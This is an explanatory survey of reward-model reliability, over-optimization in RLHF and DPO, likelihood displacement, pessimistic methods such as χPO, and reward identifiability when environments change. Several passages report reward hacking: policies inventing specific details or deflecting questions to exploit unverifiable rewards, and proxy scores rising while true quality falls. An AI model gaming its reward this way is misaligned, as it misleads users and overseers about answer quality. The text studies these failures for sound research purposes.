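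Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that every correct solution in RewardBench's mathematics section puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. A judge can therefore rank the pairs by layout without following the mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the layouts, one leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Layout may have contributed to the explicit model's 98.8% after training on mathematics and to the implicit reward's 73.7% after training on chat.

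### How reliable are separate reward models?

Explicit reward models rank answers with new wording more accurately than implicit rewards do, but small changes can still make them rank answers wrongly. Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Some alterations were ordinary, such as typos and paraphrases. Others were deliberately confusing, such as placing the preferred answer before the prompt with an instruction to ignore that answer.

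They tested seven leading explicit reward models and three generative ones. All of them lost accuracy, and some did worse than guessing on certain alterations. Neither larger models nor generative ones were clearly more robust. The explicit model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations, so a standard benchmark may not show which reward model is best.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. If s is the rating in the training data and y′ is a paraphrase of the answer y, the model minimises the average of

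(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where α controls how much the second term matters. The table compares this model with one that had ordinary training, before and after the alterations:

| RewardBench section | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
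| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points, and the other alterations lowered it by 9 to 22. The extra training reduced the losses even from alterations it did not include, which suggests that the model came to rely less on surface features in general. But the model with extra training was two to six points less accurate on the original questions. On safety, it remained less accurate than the ordinary model even after the alterations, perhaps because the training data had no examples specifically about safety.

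Accuracy can miss some of the damage. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Auditor* that researchers should also measure the judge's confidence, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the preferred answer. If a typo cuts that answer's lead from 2.2 to 0.2, the ranking is still correct but the confidence falls from 90% to 55%. Their method measures this change for many pairs and tests whether the average fall is larger than chance would produce.

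Reward models also have trouble when different users want different things. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 judges on prompts, each with four answers in different styles. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation for a workshop with teenagers. The best judge ranked 70.0% of the pairs correctly. No judge picked the right answer out of four more than 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

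The test included an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the same family, Tulu 3, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model's implicit reward ranked 55.4% correctly, so the accuracy gap also appears in models that other developers had already trained. Because Zhou and Li didn't train the two models, differences in training may account for part of the gap. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, so real users' requests might give different results.

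Zhou and Li worded each request in three ways to see whether the judges' rankings stayed the same. The best explicit model gave the same ranking of all four answers for 58% of the requests. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model asked to rank the answers directly, was almost as accurate on pairs, at 69.8%, but its ranking stayed the same for only 16% of the requests.

Other evidence is more favourable to generative reward models. *RRC* (2026) reports that they rank answers much better than explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. But they improve reinforcement learning only slightly when developers use their probabilities as scores. *RRC* attributes this to their training, which teaches them to compare answers rather than to score each one on a consistent scale. If a generative reward model reasons before giving its verdict, the probability of the verdict often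 becomes too extreme to be a useful score, even when the ranking is right.

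## What happens when training moves a model away from its preference data?

Even when a language model gets the same kinds of prompts in use as in training, its answers can be unlike any that people compared. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and some of these may be rare or missing in the preference data, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error "decision-dependent", because the language model's answers determine where the reward model has to extrapolate. Answers usually improve at first, but if training continues, they often get worse while their scores keep rising, which is known as over-optimization.

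### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

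They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A very small proxy picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers and an answer about a tornado as the best of 100. From the first answer to the second, the proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

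Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score, measured from the starting model's average, is close to

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling

d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a measures how fast quality rises at first, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise.

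Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 in the first formula. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 4 when n is about 147. Then d is 2 and the gold score is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, the highest the formula allows. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gold score falls to 3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75, the same as with about six answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. Larger language models gave better answers to begin with but peaked at almost the same distance as smaller ones. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their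 training settings.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better than average in expectation, so higher scores still mean better answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

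Later reward models have had similar weaknesses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), policies learned to supply whatever their reward model rewarded but couldn't verify, inventing specific details under one reward model and deflecting the question under another.

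### Small error, large regret

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on its training distribution and still lead to a very bad policy. The following case uses an example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. A prompt has four possible answers, and the learner knows that one of two reward functions is true. They differ only in which of two rare answers is excellent and which is worthless:

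| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Other candidate | Probability after training on the other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | about 0 |

The preference data contain 1,000 comparisons between answers from the starting model. There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears among them. If neither appears, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The wrong function is mistaken only about answers that the starting model gives one time in 1,000, so its average error on the starting model's answers is 0.001.

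The last column shows the policy that maximizes the wrong function with a KL penalty, with β set to 0.05. Its average score is 0.98, up from 0.25 for the starting model, but its average true reward has fallen from 0.25 to 0.02. Making the rare answers a thousand times rarer would cut the average error to a millionth, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer would still have a regret of 1.

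More data doesn't necessarily help. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that in one problem with four answers, the policy that picks the highest-scoring answer has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner gets. This can happen because how answers are chosen for comparison can depend on the number of comparisons, so some answers can always appear too rarely to judge.

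A result used by Huang and colleagues shows how the error can grow as the policy moves. Let ε² be the average squared error in the differences between rewards on the starting model's answers. For a policy π, let C be the average of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over the answers that π gives. The average error when comparing π's answers with the starting model's is then at most

√(C × ε²)

In the example, ε² is 0.002. A policy that always gives the safe answer has a C of 2, so its average error is at most about 0.06. A policy that always gives the rare bad answer has a C of 2,000, so the limit on its average error is 2, the largest error possible here.

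The KL penalty is too weak to reflect this. For the same two policies, the KL divergences are 0.7 and 7.6, the natural logarithms of 2 and 2,000. The risky policy's C is 1,000 times as large, but its penalty is only 11 times as large.

### The same decline without a reward model

Training directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the problem. In the four-answer example, DPO would learn the same bad policy if its policy class contained only the best policies for the two candidate reward functions.

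In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for the decline in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related direct methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

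As β fell and the models moved further from their starting points, win rates first rose and then dropped. With weak penalties, most models peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model hardly declined with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well.

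The decline was hard to detect from DPO's own measures. Rafailov and colleagues found that the quality of a model's summaries had almost no relation to its training loss or to how accurately its implicit reward ranked comparisons. Penalizing long answers didn't prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than length.

DPO's loss doesn't determine the probability of answers missing from the data, so Rafailov and colleagues also checked what probability a trained network gives them. They trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three direct methods made both sequences less likely and put substantial probability on sequences the network had never seen.

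The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimization has been very consistent across training methods and model sizes. It treats the problem as part of learning from preferences in general, not just RLHF.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

As in Song and colleagues' example, DPO can make both compared answers less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". This is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good answers, but it can also shift to answers with the opposite meaning.

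In one simple experiment, a language model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. In each run, researchers trained it with DPO on a single prompt. When the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never", the probability of "No" in the small model OLMo-1B fell from 85% to 1%, averaged over ten prompts. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

To see how this can happen, suppose that one of the last layer's weights for each word measures negation, and is 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The difference between the preferred and rejected words is 2 − 3 = −1, so training can widen the gap between their scores by making the hidden representation less negative. If the weights stay fixed and the representation moves by one unit, the scores of the three words change by −2, −3 and +2:

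| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 80% | −2 | 12.7% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | −3 | 0.6% |
| Yes | 10% | +2 | 86.7% |

The loss has gone down because "No" is now about 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the researchers labeled refusals as preferred over other answers. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the share of training requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on new requests. The training aimed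 only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

Their theory predicts that displacement will be worst when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. To measure this, they add up the hidden representations along each answer, giving H₊ for the preferred answer and H₋ for the rejected one, and calculate

H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

In two standard preference datasets, training on answer pairs with a higher score on this measure caused larger drops in the probability of the preferred answers. The number of characters that differed between the two answers didn't predict the drops.

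The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO no longer reduced refusals. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again when more were kept, so most of the correct comparisons in this dataset did more harm than good.

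A falling probability isn't always a bad sign. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the preferred answers became less likely while the summaries were improving, and quality declined only later. Razin and colleagues also think displacement may often be harmless in general chatbot training. It is more of a concern for refusals, where a small change in meaning can turn a good answer into a harmful one.

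### Staying with answers that the data cover

One remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value it could plausibly have. In the four-answer example, both candidate reward functions fit the data. The safe answer is worth 0.5 under both, while each rare answer might be worth nothing, so a pessimistic learner gives the safe answer.

Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for this approach when the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. With n comparisons, the learner falls short of the best policy by at most about

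(coverage term) × √(k / n)

The coverage term depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. In the paper's four-answer problem, the pessimistic learner's regret shrinks like 1/√n instead of staying above 0.1. But the method has to search all the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well, which isn't practical for a neural network.

Huang and colleagues found a practical version that changes one line of DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with

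π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) + log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The extra term in effect adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows in proportion to C rather than to its logarithm. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the best policy with only a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 485 million (e^20) times as likely as before. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to about 21 times, ignoring constant factors.

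In the four-answer example, χPO with the same β and the same wrong reward function gives the safe answer more than 99% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.50, compared with 0.02 for DPO. Raising β to 0.15 would increase DPO's average to 0.47, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no choice of β makes DPO work well.

They prove that χPO falls short of any chosen policy by at most a constant times

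√(C × log(N / δ) / n)

where C is the chosen policy's coverage number, N is the number of policies in the class and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The data needed to match a policy therefore grow in proportion to its C. Matching the rare good answer takes 1,000 times as many comparisons as matching the safe one. Pessimism protects the learner from rare answers that only look good, but the price is that it also misses rare answers that really are good.

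The theorem requires the policy class to contain the best policy under the combined penalty. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on C, which developers don't know. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may not follow any reward function. For example, people might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

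They compared the two methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings (first row), the difference is too small to be meaningful. χPO's advantage is that it degrades much less with bad settings, though it also got worse after four passes with the larger β.

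### Collecting new labels

Developers can also have people compare the model's current answers. In the four-answer example, the wrong reward function predicts that people will prefer the rare bad answer to the safe one 62% of the time. They actually do so 38% of the time, and 100 comparisons between the two would almost certainly reveal the mistake. That would leave only one candidate reward function, so the learner would also discover the rare good answer.

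Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score is b × d × log k higher than with one round. With a at 1, b at 0.5 and d at 6, one round gives a score of 0.6 and four rounds give 4.8. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They expected the formula to fail for very short rounds.

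*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining, with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimization decreased each round as the reward models became more accurate, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable approach, although it left the policy less room to improve.

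How developers spread out their labels also matters if labels are scarce. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested random audits, with fines for the policy. A fine of 1 on a tenth of answers and a fine of 10 on a hundredth of them both average 0.1 per answer. With the average fine held fixed, frequent audits with small fines improved the answers, according to a separate judge, while rare audits with large fines made almost no difference. Two more general remedies, a penalty on length and a combination of reward models from different families, led to worse answers than no audits.

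## Does a learned utility function carry over to a changed environment?

Ng and Russell argued for learning rewards because a reward function should still apply when the consequences of actions change. But a learner has to infer the reward from behaviour in the old environment, where many rewards may explain the same choices.

Most research on this question describes an environment by its states, its actions and its transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The agent receives a reward at every step. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. A learned reward transfers to a new environment if the policy that is best for it there is also best, or nearly best, for the true reward.

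### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. Two states are enough to illustrate them. A person is either at home or in the park. At home they can stay or take the bus, which gets to the park half the time and otherwise breaks down, leaving them at home. In the park they can stay or walk home. Each step that ends in the park earns 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.5. The best policy is to take the bus until it arrives and then stay in the park. All the rewards in this table lead to that policy:

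| Step | True reward | Scaled | Shaped | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bus and arrive | 1 | 10 | 3 | −9 |
| Take the bus and break down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in the park | 1 | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| Walk home | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, here 10, so the better of two plans is still the better one.

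Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. In the table, Φ is 4 for the park and 0 for home. The new reward looks like that of someone who loves arriving at the park but dislikes being there. Over a whole future, though, the added terms cancel out except for −Φ(starting state), so the value of every plan from the same starting state changes by the same amount. For someone in the park, the value of staying forever falls from 2 to −2, and the value of going home for good falls from 0 to −4.

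S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state, changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. The true reward for the bus trip is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 0.5. Rewards of −9 for arriving and 10 for breaking down have the same average, so we can't tell from the decision to take the bus which set of rewards is the true one.

An observer who sees only optimal behaviour can't rule out any of these changes. If the person makes mistakes at a known, Boltzmann-rational rate, the observer can also learn the scale of the reward, but still can't detect shaping or redistribution. This ambiguity doesn't matter while the environment stays the same, because optimising any function in the table produces the right policy.

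### When the consequences change

Suppose the bus company buys a new bus that always arrives. The trip is now worth 2 under the true reward. Under the redistributed reward, the trip gives −9 and then the park gives 2, which discounting reduces to 1. The total is −8, so a learner that has settled on the redistributed reward will always stay at home.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the damage can be as bad as anyone likes. Take any true reward, any old and new transition probabilities, and any list of numbers, one for each state and action. There is always a redistributed reward that explains behaviour in the old environment perfectly and whose average rewards in the new one match the list, for every state and action whose transitions have changed. For the bus, let x be the reward for arriving, y the reward for breaking down and q the new chance of arriving. The two requirements are

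0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

qx + (1 − q)y = any number on the list

The two equations in two unknowns have a solution unless q is still 0.5. Therefore, if the change affects every state and action, the old behaviour does not constrain the average rewards in the new environment.

The theorem applies to any data that don't rule out redistributing reward across next states, including data from both optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. It requires that the reward can depend on the next state, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action leaves nothing to redistribute. The theorem places no limit on the size of the rewards, and they have to be very large when the environment changes only slightly. If the bus goes from 50% to 51% reliable, x has to be about −425 and y about 426 to make the average reward for a trip −8.

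Comparisons can reveal more about the reward than observed choices can. A judge who compares a bus trip that arrived with one that broke down shows directly which is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, with Boltzmann noise, determine the reward for every step possible in the training environment but leave the reward for impossible steps completely open. If no bus ever broke down in training, the comparisons give no information about the reward for breakdowns. *GIFT* (2026) describes a related problem in robotics, where a reward learned from demonstrations with certain objects may give misleading scores when an unfamiliar object appears.

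### One expert, two utility functions

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) find similar ambiguity in people's attitudes to risk. They assume the learner knows the reward, such as money, but not the utility function, which measures how much a given total is worth to the person.

Suppose a game show contestant can press a button that pays €200 or one that pays €100, and presses the first. If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of €200 is 2, the utility of €100 could be anything in between, such as 1.99 for a very cautious contestant or 1 for someone who is neutral about risk. A policy of pressing the €100 button is only 0.01 short of optimal for the cautious contestant, but 1 short for the neutral one. Lazzati and Metelli prove that for any margin, however small, there are cases where a policy is within that margin of optimal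 under one utility function and at least 1 short under another, even though both functions fit the expert's behavior perfectly.

The environment hasn't changed in this example. A learner that maximised either function exactly would press the right button. The danger comes from maximising the wrong function approximately, and most training methods only maximise approximately. Lazzati and Metelli point out that if the aim is only to imitate the expert, the learner can avoid the problem by copying the expert's policy directly.

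Copying the earlier choice no longer helps if the €200 button starts to fail 40% of the time. The button's expected utility drops to 1.2, so the cautious contestant should switch to €100 and the neutral one shouldn't. The earlier choice is consistent with both utility functions, but no policy is now optimal for both. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen when either the transitions or the rewards change. They also prove that observing the person's optimal policies in every possible environment would determine the utility function uniquely.

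Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 participants how they would act in a small decision problem, and ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. For example, someone who has won €1,000 may take a gamble that they would refuse if they had won nothing. Standard methods for inferring rewards can't represent this dependence on past winnings because they assume that behaviour depends only on the current state.

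### Experts in two environments

Two environments can be enough if the learner makes stronger assumptions. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved this in 2021, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned their condition into one that is easy to check in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Both groups assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which excludes redistribution. They also assume that the experts maximise reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, a bonus for varying what they do. Such an expert takes each action some of the time, and how often it does so is informative.

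With one expert, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

where π is the expert's policy and v can be any function of the state. The learner is left with one undetermined number per state.

In the park example, suppose that every step that starts in the park earns 1. Changing v for the park by −8 gives an alternative that fits equally well when the bus arrives half the time:

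| Action | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bus | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in the park | 1 | −3 |
| Walk home | 1 | −7 |

This is potential shaping again, but it is no longer harmless, because the 2 for taking the bus was calculated from the old chance of arriving and stays at 2 when that chance changes. A park with a utility of −3 per step has a total of −6, or −3 after discounting by one step. Ignoring the entropy bonus, taking the bus is therefore best under the alternative only while 2 is more than 3q, where q is the chance that the bus arrives, so q must be less than two-thirds.

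An expert with a bus that is 90% reliable would still usually take it, which rules out this alternative. In general, each expert gives its own formula for the reward, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With S states, this gives a set of linear equations in 2S unknown values of v. Rolland and colleagues prove that the equations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

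rank of [ I − γT₁(a), I − γT₂(a) ], stacked over all actions a, = 2S − 1

Here T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factors may also differ. The rank is the number of independent equations, and it can't reach 2S because adding the same constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

In the park example, the rank has to be 3. The equations for staying at home and staying in the park force any change in v to be the same for both experts. If the two buses differ in reliability, the bus equation also forces that change to be the same for home and for the park, so the rank is 3. If they are equally reliable, the rank is only 2.

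Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 cells, where moves had a 20% chance of going astray in one environment and a 40% chance in the other. They recovered the true reward up to a constant. The condition can also hold when both experts act in the same environment but discount the future at different rates.

Watching experts, however many, can't reveal the full reward function if the state includes something that no action can influence, such as the weather. A person may enjoy sunshine, but they can't bring it about, so their actions don't show how much they enjoy it. Not knowing this is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned in two environments works in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with random wind, watching four experts who had faced different winds was enough to find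 an optimal policy for new wind conditions, though not to determine the reward.

### Experts who are only nearly optimal

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, a learner can only find a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward can be the exact opposite of the true one.

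The counterexample has a good state, with a reward of 1, and a bad state, with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the next state is bad 75% of the time whatever the expert does. In the second, it is bad 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises that chance to 25% + β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, the experts have almost no influence over what happens, so they are nearly optimal even for a reward of −1 in the good state.

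The mistake shows up in a third environment, where the bad state always leads to the good one and an agent in the good state can choose to stay or leave. If we ignore the entropy bonus, an agent with the reversed reward always leaves the good state, so it spends half its time in the bad one. An agent with the true reward would stay in the good state and spend at most one step in the bad one.

The rank condition checks whether the two environments differ in the right way but not by how much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference with an angle θ, which is zero when the condition fails and tiny in their counterexample. If each expert falls at most e short of optimal under the learned reward, then the loss in any new environment with the same states and actions is at most

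e / (c × sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. The bound can also be hopelessly loose because c is often minute. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, one factor in the bound is e^20, or about 485 million. It describes the worst case, though, and typical losses may be far smaller.

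Learning from a single expert is enough when the environment changes only slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss stays small if the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward and the new transitions are close enough to the old ones. This fits the bus example, where a slight change in reliability did little harm unless the rewards were enormous.

In another experiment, two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. One of the new environments had no wind, but its actions were rotated, so each command moved the agent in a different direction than before. An agent that copied the experts' commands would go the wrong way at every step, but one that planned with the right reward could adapt. The learned reward transferred better when the experts had faced stronger winds, which made their two environments more different.

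### What an adaptable agent must know about the world

The agent in the rotated grid has to know what each command now does, as well as what is rewarded. Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that this is true of adaptable agents in general, even if their developers never trained them to model their environments.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent is optimal after every change in a large set, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its utility, including factors the agent never observes directly.

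The method looks for points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 2, so the agent should carry one if the chance of getting wet is above 50%. The observer wants to know what chance of rain the agent's decisions reflect. They tell the agent that a sprinkler will soak the path with probability m, whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is p, the chance of getting wet is m + (1 − m)p. If the agent starts to carry an umbrella when m reaches 37.5%, then

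0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

and p is 20%. Similar questions about other variables reveal what causes what.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient to find a good policy after any such change, for any utility function over the modelled variables.

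Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and change the goal instead. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

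To find out how reliable the bus is, an observer could give the agent an either-or goal: take the bus 100 times and arrive at most k times, or take it 100 times and arrive more than k times. The agent has to commit to one half of the goal with its first action. If the bus arrives 70% of the time, a competent agent will bet on "more than k" when k is 40 and on "at most k" when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches reveals the chance of arriving. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

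√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001.

The theorem requires long-range goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered an accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals, as long as it did well on average.

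Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two things always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this as soon as someone interferes with one of them.

### Must the agent also contain a utility function?

Neither theorem implies that an agent has to represent a utility function. Richens and Everitt assume one fixed utility function, which the observer already knows. The umbrella example depends on that knowledge, because the utility function determines the 50% threshold. An observer who didn't know the utility function could explain the switch at 37.5% by a 20% chance of rain and a threshold of 50%, or equally well by a 60% chance of rain and a threshold of 75%.

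Richens and colleagues use no reward function. The agent receives its goal as an input, like an instruction to a chatbot, so it has to understand and pursue goals that others supply but needn't have any of its own. The researchers describe their theorem as the missing member of a family that includes planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives the world model from a policy and its goals.

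There is still some reason to think that an adaptable agent's behaviour must contain much of its utility function. In the umbrella example, the observer could cover the path against rain, so that the agent gets wet only if the sprinkler runs. The agent would then switch when m reaches 50%, whatever it believes about the weather, which would show that it considers getting wet twice as bad as carrying an umbrella. Rolland and colleagues' theorem supports a more general version of this argument. If one agent acts optimally in two sufficiently different environments, and the observer knows both environments, the agent's two policies determine its reward up to a constant. The agent's behaviour then contains its reward function in the same sense that it contains a world model.

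That argument has the same weaknesses as the method for learning rewards. It requires an exactly optimal agent with an entropy bonus, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's counterexample shows that the behavior of a nearly optimal agent may not determine even the sign of the reward. It also can't identify preferences that don't affect any choice in the two environments.

The word "contain" is also questionable. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would contain a world model by this definition, since an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They make a similar point about older theorems in decision theory, which show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a utility function.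 It may be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, but that wouldn't show that the agent had learned either.

Work in 2026 has mostly extended the results about world models. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a version for agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below 50%, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the halves of each either-or goal would succeed at least half as often as the best agent without knowing anything about the bus. The proof also needs far fewer goals than the original theorem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent with low average regret on certain prediction tasks must keep track in memory of the distinctions those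 tasks depend on. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) does include a reward function, but takes it as given and calculates how much an optimal policy for it reveals about the environment.

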